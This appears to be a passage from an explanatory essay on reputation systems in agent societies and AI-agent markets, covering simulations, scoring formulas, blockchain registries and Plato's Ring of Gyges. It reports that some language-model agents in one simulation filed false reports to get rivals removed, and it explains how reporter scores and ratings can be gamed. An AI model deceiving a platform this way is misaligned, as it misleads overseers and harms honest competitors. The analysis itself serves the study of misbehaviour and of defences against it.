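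Good players withhold even when only one of the other two is bad. If they withheld only when both were bad, a free rider could profit for as long as it found two good partners. Withholding when one player is bad stops free riding before it spreads, so groups with two bad members are rare and the rule for them matters little. But it also hurts the innocent third player, which cannot happen in a two-player game.

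Some of these rules also fail if too many players already have bad reputations. Under 12 of the 128 combinations, there is a tipping point in the share of players with good reputations. If the share falls below it, players with bad reputations rarely meet enough good partners to redeem themselves, and almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation.

Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game, calling the two choices X and Y so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the answer. Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as image scoring does. They became more willing to approve of withholding when the prompt explained that it can be justified or when the prompt summarised the successful rules for pairs, especially if both other players were bad. But when only one player in the group was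 bad, they usually still condemned a good player for withholding.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that everyone agrees on who has a bad reputation. Where people disagree, withholding from a whole group because of one suspected member could do more harm than forgiving. Pires and colleagues found that image scoring, the more forgiving rule, held up better in pairs when opinions were private.

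### Sharing a reputation with others

Observers may also blame a bad act on a group instead of the individual. Suppose an agent saves 2 by refusing to help, but would normally lose 4 in future help as a result. If ten agents share one reputation and the loss falls equally on all of them, the refuser loses only 0.4. The other nine lose 3.6 between them, although they did nothing wrong. A shared reputation also weakens the incentive to give, because the whole group gets credit for what one agent gave up.

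In *Modelling stereotyping in cooperation systems*, Bedewi, Whitaker and colleagues simulated 100 agents who judged each other by visible traits. Each trait had a reputation, and an agent's reputation was the average of its traits' reputations. An agent's gifts and unjustified refusals changed the reputation of every trait it had. Agents tended to copy whoever was doing best. Cooperation fell rapidly once more than about 15 agents shared a single trait, because free riders could benefit from the reputation that others had earned. It fell further when agents dealt mainly with others who had the same trait.

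A group's reputation can also be so easy to ruin that its members have nothing left to protect. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, extended the earlier food-search simulation, in which norm-followers, unlike cheats, never attack an agent that is eating its own food. He divided 25 norm-followers and 25 cheats into groups. A norm-follower that was attacked while eating its own food permanently branded the attacker's whole group as cheats. Norm-followers told one another which groups they had branded, and stopped respecting the food of anyone in those groups.

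Hales measured success by each side's total energy after 2,000 cycles:

| How agents assigned reputations | Norm-followers | Cheats |
|---|---|---|
| To individuals | 3,880 | 4,317 |
| To ten groups, each all norm-followers or all cheats | 4,370 | 3,906 |
| To two groups, one of norm-followers and one of cheats | 4,559 | 3,730 |
| To the same two groups after swapping one member | 3,993 | 4,146 |
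| To ten groups chosen at random | 3,820 | 4,286 |

When groups were uniform, branding protected norm-followers from cheats they had never met, because a single victim was enough to expose the whole group. But after just one agent was swapped between the two groups, the cheats again did better than the norm-followers. The cheat among the norm-followers gave the whole group a bad reputation, so others attacked even those members who had never attacked anyone. Norm-followers who retaliated against a branded group could also give their own group a bad reputation, and once every group had one, good conduct no longer protected anyone.

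This collapse happens partly because Hales's rule never lets a group regain a good reputation. Less extreme rules may do better. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) finds that judging agents by their group can produce more or less cooperation than judging them individually, depending on how widely reputations are shared.

People also generalise in this way about software. In an experiment with 720 participants, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an immoral act by one chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of that chatbot and of chatbots in general. The same happened with human assistants. The chatbot that acted immorally therefore still had an incentive to behave well, but well-behaved chatbots lost reputation too. If all the chatbots are copies of one system, the generalisation may be as useful as it was in Hales's uniform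 groups. Otherwise, a developer that makes its chatbot more ethical shares the reputational benefit with less careful rivals.

Giving each agent its own identity restores the link between conduct and reputation, even if that identity partly overlaps with others'. When Bedewi and colleagues gave one agent many traits and let each of its partners share only one, cooperation lasted until the agent had about 30 to 35 traits. They suggest that an agent with several traits can keep part of its reputation for itself, as long as others do not share all of those traits.

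## Reputation that can be repaired, spent or replaced

A bad act can also damage an agent's reputation without hurting the agent much. Observers see the act, condemn it and tell others, but the agent soon repairs its reputation, is about to leave and won't need it, or takes a new identity.

### Repairing a reputation

In the simulation by Hegde and colleagues, an agent that steals 20 units must give away 60 extra units to restore its reputation under the default weights, which have a negativity bias. It must give 20 without the bias, and about 7 on average with the default weights reversed. The agent therefore gives away more than it stole only under negativity bias. Even then, gifts it would have made anyway help repair its reputation, so an agent at the reputation ceiling can steal occasionally without lasting damage to its reputation.

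Other systems score an agent by the proportion of its acts that were good. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, show how agents could exploit such a score. They simulated language-model agents that competed to market products on social media, to give users the better chatbot reply, or to catch fish in a shared lake. Agents could report rivals for breaking the rules, and the platform could remove the accused. Half the agents in each simulation were bad, including some models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. In the marketing and chatbot contests, these models filed false reports to remove competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to.

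The platform therefore needs to know which reporters to believe. Ye and Steinhardt score each reporter's reliability as

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + n_v}{\alpha + \beta + n_v + n_f}$$

where $n_v$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of its reports that turned out to be valid and false. This is a Beta-Binomial estimate, which treats a new reporter as if it had already filed α valid reports and β false ones. With α at 2 and β at 1, everyone starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused agent. When the total reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the accusation, and the platform removes the accused if the check confirms it. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but it takes three from reporters with a score of 0.25.

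A valid report adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of an agent's score, while a false one adds 1 only to the denominator. If half of the agent's reports are false, its score therefore settles at 0.5, and it can keep filing false reports at that rate indefinitely without lowering the score further.

Counting each false report *k* times in the bottom of the fraction makes the score settle at a lower level. With *k* = 3, each pair of reports adds 1 to the top and 1 + 3 = 4 to the bottom, so the half-false reporter settles at 0.25. If a share *p* of an agent's reports are false, its score settles at

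$$\frac{1-p}{1+(k-1)p}$$

Ye and Steinhardt describe *k* as how many times more a false report lowers the score than a valid one raises it, but this is only roughly right. With *k* = 3, a newcomer's score rises by 0.08 if its first report is valid and falls by 0.33, four times as much, if it is false. An agent with 100 valid reports loses only 0.03 by filing a false one, so a long record of valid reports reduces the penalty for a new false one.

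To stop scores from settling, Ye and Steinhardt make the penalty escalate. An agent's first false report counts as 3, its second as 6, its third as 9, and so on. For a reporter that alternates between valid and false reports, the three rules give these scores:

| Reports filed, half of them false | Each false report counts once | Each counts three times | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
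| 4 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| In the long run | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

A more careful manipulator would build up its score with valid reports first, then file false ones. Out of 300 reports, it could file 100 false ones without falling below its starting score if each false report counted once, 42 if each counted three times, and 9 under the escalating penalty.

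However, the escalating penalty also lowers the scores of honest reporters, because any constant rate of error eventually brings the score to 0. A reporter that is wrong 5 per cent of the time scores 0.68 after 100 reports, but only 0.20 after 1,000. This is lower than the long-run score of a reporter that files false reports half the time when each false report counts three times. A long-lived system would therefore have to stop counting old mistakes after a while.

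In simulations, Ye and Steinhardt combined the three contests with four kinds of bad agent and measured how well each scheme removed rule-breakers while sparing the innocent. The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. In 10 of them, it beat the version that counts false reports once. A harsher scheme, which removed anyone whose report failed the check, did best in several combinations but did worse than random removal in one, because it also punished honest mistakes.

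These results come from two academics comparing schemes they designed themselves. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so they probably reveal little about long-run scores, and every agent was either good or bad. The formula also counts all reports equally. A reporter could earn its standing by reporting trivial offences and then use it to make a serious false accusation, just as a seller could deliver cheap goods honestly and then cheat on an expensive order.

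### Agents with nothing left to protect

Suppose everyone knows that a society will play the donation game for exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, selfish agents give to nobody, whatever their partners' reputations, because there are no later partners to return the favour. Since a good reputation brings no gifts in the tenth round, agents have no reason to earn one in the ninth. They withhold then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

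Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Two agents who follow it end with nothing, although each would have earned 30 if both had given in all ten rounds. The same reasoning stops Strulovici's agencies from testing their blood samples.

The argument assumes that all agents are selfish, that they know this about each other, and that they know which round is the last. If nobody knows which round is the last, an agent's reputation could always matter in a later one. In the earlier example, a refusal saved the agent 2 but lost it 0.4 in each later encounter, so giving is the better choice if the agent expects more than five later encounters. It can expect that many if each encounter has more than a five-in-six chance of being followed by another.

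Cooperation can also survive known departure dates if members leave at different times. Under simple standing, a departing agent's partners would damage their own reputations by refusing to help it, so they keep helping it until it misbehaves. The agent therefore has a reason to behave well until it has about five encounters left, and the society loses only the last few gifts each member would have made.

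Backward induction also fails if agents suspect that some partners are not selfish. Suppose a partner either reciprocates by playing tit-for-tat or never gives at all. The agent can find out by giving in the first round. If it then copies the partner's moves and withholds in the last round, it does better on average than an agent that never gives, as long as the chance that the partner reciprocates is more than

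$$\frac{2}{3n-1}$$

where *n* is the number of rounds. With two rounds, the chance must be more than 40 per cent, but with ten rounds, about 7 per cent is enough. The agent still withholds in the last round, so its belief in reciprocators delays the bad act without preventing it.

The donation game understates how harmful these last acts can be, because every refusal saves the same 2 units. In a market, clients entrust more money to a seller with a better reputation, so that seller can steal more when it leaves.

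### Starting again under a new name

An agent that cheats can escape its bad reputation if it can return under a new name. If the simulation by Hegde and colleagues allowed this, returning agents would start again at a reputation of 0.5. An agent already at 0.5 could then steal without any lasting loss of reputation. A thief with a reputation of 0 would gain up to 2.5 units in each everyday exchange by changing its name.

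Starting newcomers at 0 would remove this advantage, but honest newcomers would then suffer for what others had done. With the default donation weight, and ignoring everyday exchanges, they would need about 63 gifts to reach 0.5, which would take most of a run.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the decision to cheat and start again. The agent sells a service. Its reputation consists of an average score and the depth of the track record behind it, each between 0 and 1. Clients entrust more business *v* to the agent when its score is higher and its record is deeper. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee *f* per unit of business and choose how much effort *q* to put into improving its future score, or it can steal a share θ of the business. If it steals, it loses any deposit *s* required per unit of business, pays a cost *r* to re-establish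 itself, and continues with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

The temptation to cheat is the difference between what cheating and honesty are worth to the agent:

$$\Delta = (\theta - s - f)\,v - r + L + \gamma V_{\text{cheat}} - \max_q\,[\gamma V_{\text{honest}}(q) - c(q)]$$

Here *L* is the return an honest agent gives up on the money tied up in its deposit, and *c*(*q*) is the cost of effort. $V_{\text{cheat}}$ and $V_{\text{honest}}$ are the most the agent can earn from the next period onwards if it cheats or stays honest now, and γ is how much it values a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. The agent cheats if Δ is positive.

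An agent in its last encounter has γ = 0 and no need to re-establish itself, so without a deposit it cheats whenever it can steal more than its fee. For other agents, a better reputation increases the future earnings they could lose by cheating, but also the amount they can steal now.

With the parameters that Gatta and colleagues use in their numerical work, a small change in γ can decide whether honesty pays. The agent can steal 0.7 per unit of business or earn a fee of 0.06. If reputations change very slowly and γ is 0.95, a permanent stream of fees is worth 1.2 per unit, so honesty pays. If γ is 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.6, and temptation grows with reputation. With a re-entry cost of 0.05 and almost no business after a restart, the agent stays honest while it handles less than about 45 per cent of the maximum business and cheats once it handles more, so the main risk comes from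 the agents with the best reputations.

How much business an agent loses by cheating also depends on whether it keeps its identity. Suppose an agent has a score and a track record of 0.81 each, and the latest feedback makes up a tenth of its score. If it cheats and keeps its identity, its score falls to 0.73, but its track record continues to grow. Its business falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, so it can cheat its clients again in the next period for nearly as much. If cheating forces it to restart under a new identity, its business falls to 0.01.

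Gatta and colleagues prove that a forced restart makes cheating less attractive, or at least no more so, whenever the surviving reputation would be better than a newcomer's. Everything else in the formula is the same, so the difference in temptation is

$$\gamma\,(V_{\text{keep}} - V_{\text{restart}})$$

which cannot be negative, because a better reputation never reduces future earnings. The proof values each reputation the same under both penalties, although the penalty itself affects what a reputation is worth. When Gatta and colleagues let these values adjust in numerical tests, agents still generally had reason to cheat in fewer situations if they had to restart.

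This is consistent with the concern about identities that are easy to replace. An agent that can choose whether to restart under a new name will do so only when that leaves it better off, so the option helps agents whose old names are worthless, while a forced restart hurts agents whose old names still have value. A reputation system therefore needs to prevent cheats from keeping good names and from easily exchanging bad names for new ones.

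The model is theoretical and has not yet been tested against market data. It follows a single agent, replaces chance events with averages, and assumes that misconduct always leads to the penalty. All three researchers work at Italian universities, and one acknowledges support from a project under an agreement with the bank UniCredit.

### Reputation in AI-agent markets

AI agents now buy and sell services from each other in markets where anyone can create an identity. The best-known reputation system for them is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. One registry lists agents and another records feedback about them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered AI-agent identities by October 2026.

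Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and every feedback record on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. To find fake reviewers, they looked for accounts that had received their first funds from the same source:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
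| Share with a valid registration file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

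An agent's owner cannot rate it directly but can open other accounts to do so. Reviewers do not need to have dealt with the agent, and Zhang and colleagues note that more than 98 per cent of the feedback records contain neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Payments for honest feedback would not solve this, because they reward reviewers for agreeing with each other, and one person can control both reviewers' accounts.

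A single reviewer can also outweigh all the others, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. To move an agent's average from *m* to a target τ after *n* ratings, a reviewer submits

$$(n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to 0, so ruining an honest agent's reputation can be as cheap as buying a good one for a dishonest agent.

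These figures describe the registry's raw scores. The designers of ERC-8004 warn against averaging all feedback and expect users to choose which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that no system for rating reviewers existed yet. A buyer could easily ignore a rating of −155,000, but not a fake rating of 100. A shared source of funds doesn't prove that reviewers are fake, since a platform might fund many genuine users' accounts. Xiong and colleagues are academics who shared their findings with the standard's designers and took the designers' comments into account.

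*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) confirms that the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how much a reputation system is used. It found BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of identities but 2 per cent of feedback, while Base had 10.5 per cent of identities and 79 per cent of feedback. But it counted 11,705 feedback records on BNB Smart Chain, far fewer than Xiong and colleagues did, even though it counted more than twice as many agents there. The two studies probably define feedback differently, so the exact totals deserve caution.

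ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so an agent's owner can sell its identity when leaving the market. If buyers pay more for a good reputation, the owner has a reason to protect it until the sale. However, the buyer may want the identity only to cheat the agent's clients.

Payments are harder to fake than ratings, so *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider by who has paid it. If a buyer already uses provider A, payments to provider B from A's other customers count in B's favour, but only up to the amount those customers have spent at A. A cheat can create any number of fake customers, but they have to spend real money at honest providers before their payments to the cheat count.

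Ramji and colleagues collected 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They tested the ratings on a 90-day window with 24.4 million payments, using only the 813 buyers who went on to pay an established provider for the first time. They then calculated what a simulated attacker would have to spend to reach the top of all 813 buyers' lists:

| Rating method | Buyers whose next new provider ranked first | Cost of reaching first place | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
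|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin was about as accurate as counting shared customers and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. An attacker would need $8,259, which is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent. But an attacker targeting only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would need $291. New buyers and new providers also have no rating.

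The test measured whether ratings predicted whom a buyer would pay next, not whether that provider was honest. A provider that takes a payment and delivers nothing still gains a paying customer in the record, so it loses reputation only if customers stop coming back. A customer's failure to return is a weak signal in this market, because about half of all buyer-provider pairs had dealt with each other only once, and fewer than 3 per cent of the buyers in the window paid anyone in the following 30 days. The security proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker, so it does not cover a provider that serves customers honestly and then uses its reputation to cheat.

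Ramji and colleagues work for Circle, which issues the digital currency used for most of these payments and would benefit if the market grew. They put the total number of ERC-8004 ratings at fewer than 4,000, which is about right for Ethereum alone. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 155,000 on the three blockchains, so voluntary ratings are less scarce than Ramji and colleagues suggest, though most may be worthless.

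### Deposits, entry costs and limits on exposure

If reputation alone does not deter cheating, a market can make cheating more expensive or leave less to steal. The model of Gatta and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much is needed. In the example where γ is 0.9, agents with good reputations cheat unless the market adopts a remedy. Assuming that money tied up in a deposit could otherwise earn 3 per cent per period, any one of these would keep all of them honest:

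| Remedy | Size needed | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit that a cheat loses | About 8% of the business handled | Honest agents, whose money is tied up |
| Higher cost of re-entry | 0.105 instead of 0.05 | Honest newcomers, if the market cannot tell them from returning cheats |
| Limit on business per agent | About 45% of the maximum | Agents with good reputations, who cannot grow |

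Only the deposit deters an agent that is leaving for good, and it would then have to be much larger, about two-thirds of the business handled. Re-entry costs don't deter an agent that will never return. A limit on business reduces how much the agent can steal but doesn't stop it from stealing.

Gatta and colleagues show that raising the required deposit does not make honest agents put more effort into their work, and may make them put in less, because tying up money makes extra business less profitable. They suggest paying interest on deposits to reduce this effect. Deposits also require someone to decide when an agent has cheated. If bad ratings alone were enough to forfeit a deposit on the ERC-8004 registries, a rival could destroy it for a few cents. Independent evaluators would be safer, but Ramji and colleagues mention minimum fees of around $1, while the median payment in their data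 is 1 cent.

An entry fee needs no judge, since everyone pays it on joining, but honest agents never get it back as they would a deposit. With the numbers in the table, a newcomer would pay 0.105 to join but at first earn only 0.0006 per period in fees. A high entry fee could therefore deter honest newcomers with little money more than it deters a cheat who expects to steal much more than the fee.

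Zhang and colleagues propose AgentValve, a system that limits how much buyers can lose. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of agents between buyer and seller has enough unused trust to cover it. The payment reserves that trust. Good or neutral feedback releases it for later payments, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to a group of cheats. Honest buyers can then have at most 20 units at risk with the whole group at any time. The cheats can create thousands of identities that trust each other without limit, but every payment from an honest buyer must still pass through one of those two links. A new provider can get its first link by paying a fee to one of the agents that the system trusts from the start.

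Cheats could also pose as buyers and use up honest agents' trust with false complaints. To prevent this, AgentValve gives buyers trust only after they have paid an honest seller and left good feedback, and it limits the length of the chains. With a limit of four links, for example, cheats can destroy at most three units of trust between honest agents for each unit they pay to honest sellers.

In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, but the attacks were artificial and the system is a prototype. It also relies on its initial trusted agents being honest. One of the researchers works at Google and another has a post at Mysten Labs, a blockchain company. Approving a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, at least four times the median payment that Ramji and colleagues recorded. That cost may be reasonable for large purchases, but a buyer making a 1-cent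 payment would do better to risk losing the money.

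## Whether agents would in fact lower their standards

Deposits, entry fees and limits on exposure are worth their cost only if agents would otherwise misbehave. Hegde and colleagues suggested that well-regarded agents might become less ethical, but they inferred this from flat curves, in runs where no agent's level of ethics could change. The inference needs four premises:

1. An agent's level of ethics can change, and it moves towards whatever pays the agent most.
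2. The less ethical act pays more at the moment of choice.
3. Only the prospect of losing reputation holds the agent back.
4. Over some range of conduct, reputation does not respond.

If all four are true, an agent above the responsive range will lower its standards until others begin to think less of it. It will stop near the edge of the range, where further thefts would lose it more in cooperation than they brought in. For example, with a donation weight of 0.03 and a theft weight of 0.01, an agent with a perfect reputation would settle at an ethics level of about 0.39.

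An agent below the range has no reputation left to lose, so the same premises imply that it will eventually stop giving altogether.

The premise about reputation is the best supported of the four, since ceilings on reputation, unseen acts and replaceable identities can all let an agent act badly without losing reputation. Whether the other three premises hold depends on the agent and its situation.

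### When the worse act does not pay

Whether an agent gains by lowering its standards depends on the game. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares three games, each played by pairs of agents that learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's payoff was 1 higher if it defected than if it cooperated, whatever its partner did. Agents trained to maximize only their own payoff learned to defect against every kind of partner.

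In the stag hunt, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag, or either can defect and catch a hare alone. An agent whose partner cooperates does worse by defecting, earning 4 instead of 5. Selfish agents reached mutual cooperation with most of the morally motivated partners in more than 55 per cent of runs. But when two selfish agents met, both defected in 36 per cent of runs, because an agent that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too, earning 2 instead of 1.

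Selfish agents need no reputational incentive to behave well when good conduct already benefits them, as long as they trust each other. The society of givers and thieves is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that steals instead of giving is always 40 units better off at first.

### Moral rules that evolve

Testing whether agents' standards shift towards behaviour that benefits them requires agents whose standards can change. In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) simulated a population whose moral rules evolved. Each run began with 200 agents on a grid, where they had to eat to survive and lived for at most 100 rounds. Each agent's five to seven rules, such as "steal from the nearest agent if it is young", determined whether it wandered, looked for food, stole or shared. Children inherited a mixture of their parents' rules, with occasional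 mutations. Rules that helped agents survive and reproduce became more common, although no individual revised its own rules.

Stealing brought in 25 units of health and foraging at most 20, so the worse act often paid more. Spronck and Berendsen ran each version of the society 20 times, for 20,000 rounds, and recorded what adult agents did in the last 5,000:

| What the rules could take into account | Share of actions that were thefts | Share that were gifts |
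|---|---|---|
| Others' age, health and distance | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Each agent's own memory of who gave and who stole | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Reputation based on the balance of gifts and thefts | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Reputation that one gift made good for life | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| Reputation that one theft made bad for life | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The version in which one gift earned a good reputation for life comes closest to a reputation ceiling, because an agent could then steal until it died and keep its good name. Agents gave more often than in the other versions but stole about as much as when reputation followed the balance of their acts. Theft rose from 35.0 to 37.8 per cent, but results varied so much between runs that this could easily be chance. The results fit the prediction that a permanent good name does not restrain theft, but they don't show that it increases theft.

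The drop to 20 per cent is too large to be due to chance. When a single theft ruined an agent's reputation for life, agents evolved rules for stealing from those with bad reputations. Thieves robbed one another, and many died before they were old enough to reproduce. A known thief still had no reputation left to lose by stealing again, so theft became rarer mainly because thieves left fewer children.

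The first row differs from the others in more than the absence of memory and reputation. When Spronck and Berendsen added memory or reputation, they also stopped the rules from singling out the nearest or weakest neighbour, and that change alone may have reduced theft. Their reputation results also include only societies in which agents no longer fell back on a built-in instinct to forage.

### Learners that never discover what a good name is worth

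Agents that learn from their own experience may never discover that a good reputation benefits them. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) had ten learning agents play a donation game under stern judging, a rule for assigning reputations that can in theory sustain cooperation. A central observer applied the rule almost without error. Each agent saw its partner's reputation, chose whether to help, and gradually came to prefer whichever choice had earned it more. One time in ten it acted at random, so that it kept trying alternatives.

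Models in which agents copy their more successful neighbours predict 70 to 75 per cent cooperation when the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. But at that ratio, the agents that learned cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation regardless of behaviour. When the recipient gained ten times what the helper gave up, they still reached only 40 per cent cooperation.

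Agents begin by acting more or less at random, so an agent that helps gives up some of its own payoff and its good reputation brings no reliable reward. Most soon learn to withhold help from everyone, and after that a good reputation is worthless. The agents also had to agree on what the two labels meant, since they weren't told that a reputation of 1 was the good one.

These agents never acquired a high standard, so they had none to lower. They moved towards behaviour that had been rewarded in their own experience, although different behaviour would have been rewarded if they had all persisted with it.

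A thief in the society of Hegde and colleagues would face a similar obstacle, because its reputation stays at 0 if it gives only a little more often. With the default weights, jumping directly from a level of ethics of 0.2 to 0.9 would eventually leave the thief better off, but by the method used earlier, the extra cooperation would take about 1,200 iterations to make up for the gifts. With the weights reversed, it would take about 280.

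An impatient learner might also fall well below the edge of the responsive range. Stealing instead of giving brings in 40 units at once, while the resulting loss of cooperation is at most 0.16 units in each later exchange. If an agent values a payoff one exchange from now at a fraction γ of the same payoff today, the future loss is worth at most

$$\frac{0.16\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The loss exceeds 40 only if γ is above about 0.996. Anastassacos and colleagues set γ at 0.99, which would put the loss at about 16. An agent with that γ would steal at every opportunity, even where reputation responded fully. The conclusion that agents stop at the edge therefore applies only to very patient agents.

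### When reputation is enough for learners

Anastassacos and colleagues added agents that always helped recipients with good reputations and refused those with bad ones. When two agents in ten behaved this way from the start, the rest learned to do the same, because helping now brought a return.

The task was much harder when agents also had to learn how to judge each other. Even when half the population followed the fixed strategy, the learners cooperated only 30 per cent of the time. This rose to 80 per cent when each learner also received an intrinsic reward, one that comes from the agent itself, equal to the payoff it would have earned by playing against its own copy. Most of these societies settled on image scoring, which judges only the act.

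Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* that learners can sometimes come to cooperate with reputation alone. In their game, two players each had four coins and could put them into a pool, which was multiplied and then split equally. With a multiplier of 1.5, this was a prisoner's dilemma, since contributing all four coins cost a player one coin and gained its partner three. Simple learners came to contribute reliably under the same assessment rule as in the 2021 experiment.

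Orzan and colleagues attribute the better result to the smaller gap between what two cooperators and two defectors earn. That explanation is unconvincing because help was worth only three times what the helper gave up, which should have made cooperation harder than at a ratio of five. Two other differences may matter more. Their agents acted at random in 1 per cent of choices instead of 10, and they also played a game in which contributors got back at least what they put in, so they could earn good reputations without losing anything.

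Reputation was less effective when agents were unsure which game they were playing. Orzan and colleagues gave more sophisticated learners noisy information about the multiplier and measured how often they contributed when its true value was 1.5. Some versions included steering agents, which always followed the norm as far as they could tell what game they were in:

| What the society had | Share of cooperative choices |
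|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor intrinsic rewards | 16% |
| Reputation | 33% |
| Intrinsic rewards | 45% |
| Reputation and intrinsic rewards | 49% |
| Reputation, with half the agents steering | 64% |
| Reputation, with nine in ten agents steering | 98% |

The last result is of limited use, because a society in which nine agents in ten already follow the norm hardly needs an incentive. With that many steering agents, learners also picked up the habit of contributing without learning when it helped anyone. In a game where contributing destroyed money, cooperation rose to 45 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when the society had neither reputation nor intrinsic rewards.

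Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, infer from the 2021 experiment that reputation alone is not a strong factor in cooperation. Given the later result, that inference is too broad. But their own simulations suggest that reputation works better in combination with other mechanisms, because letting agents punish their partners promoted cooperation more effectively when agents could also see reputations and choose whom to deal with. Agents in such a society risk punishment as well as a bad reputation, so a reputation ceiling removes only one of their reasons to behave well.

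Reputation can also promote cooperation without directly rewarding it. In the model of *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), it does this by changing how much weight agents give to different sources of information as they learn. An agent that had learned to cooperate this way would not necessarily stop when further good acts no longer improved its reputation.

### Agents that become kinder as they prosper

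An agent's standards can also change whether or not the change benefits the agent. In *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, Kremer-Herman and Jiang used Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents gather sugar and spice to stay alive. Each agent had a selfishness between 0 and 1, which set how much weight it gave to its own happiness compared with that of others. Each turn, its selfishness rose by 0.01 if its reserves would last for less time than on the previous turn, and fell by 0.01 otherwise.

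Kremer-Herman and Jiang started 200 societies at each of three levels of selfishness, once with fixed selfishness and once with this rule. They counted how many died out within 5,000 turns:

| Starting selfishness | Died out with fixed selfishness | Died out with adjustable selfishness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruists) | 83 | 61 |
| 0.5 (equal weight to everyone) | 0 | 13 |
| 1 (egoists) | 89 | 26 |

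The egoists became much less selfish and the altruists somewhat more selfish. Average selfishness settled near 0.52 for the egoists and 0.25 for the altruists. These averages are too low because Kremer-Herman and Jiang counted every extinct society as having a selfishness of 0. Correcting for this gives about 0.60 and 0.36 for the societies that survived.

None of these agents adjusted its selfishness to protect a reputation. They became kinder when they were doing well, whereas according to the argument, prosperous agents with good reputations will lower their standards. Kremer-Herman and Jiang programmed them to act this way, so the result isn't evidence of how other agents would behave. It does show that an agent able to change its standards need not lower them whenever it would benefit from doing so.

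Being able to adjust was not always an advantage. None of the societies that began by giving everyone equal weight died out when selfishness was fixed, but 13 did when agents could change it. Their selfishness dropped sharply in the harsh early turns, when they needed some of it to survive.

### The Ring of Gyges

The claim that only reputation keeps agents from acting badly appears in the second book of Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would behave alike, because people are just only when they cannot get away with injustice.

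He then sets a harder test by imagining a thoroughly unjust man whom everyone believes to be just, and a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust and who suffers terribly for it. If justice is valuable only for the reputation it brings, the unjust man has the better life.

Socrates replies that justice is a healthy order within the soul, in which reason governs anger and appetite. A tyrant who gets away with everything is still ruled by his own desires. A just person therefore has reason to act the same way with or without the ring. Socrates makes this case before he returns to the good reputation that justice usually earns.

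Glaucon predicts what people would do and also judges what would be good for them. The argument that agents would lower their standards depends only on the prediction. Even if Socrates is right that injustice harms the unjust, people who don't believe him may still use the ring to act unjustly.

The ring is also a more extreme case than a reputation ceiling. It hides every crime, including murder, while an agent at the ceiling can get away with only as many bad acts as its good ones make up for. Someone who would not use the ring to kill might still cheat occasionally at the reputation ceiling.

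### What people do when nobody can tell

In a typical experiment on honesty, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and higher numbers earn more money. Nobody can tell whether any particular person lied, so lying carries little risk to a person's reputation. Researchers can still estimate how many people lied by comparing the reports with what fair dice would produce. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in total, and found that people on average passed up about three-quarters of the money they could have made by lying.

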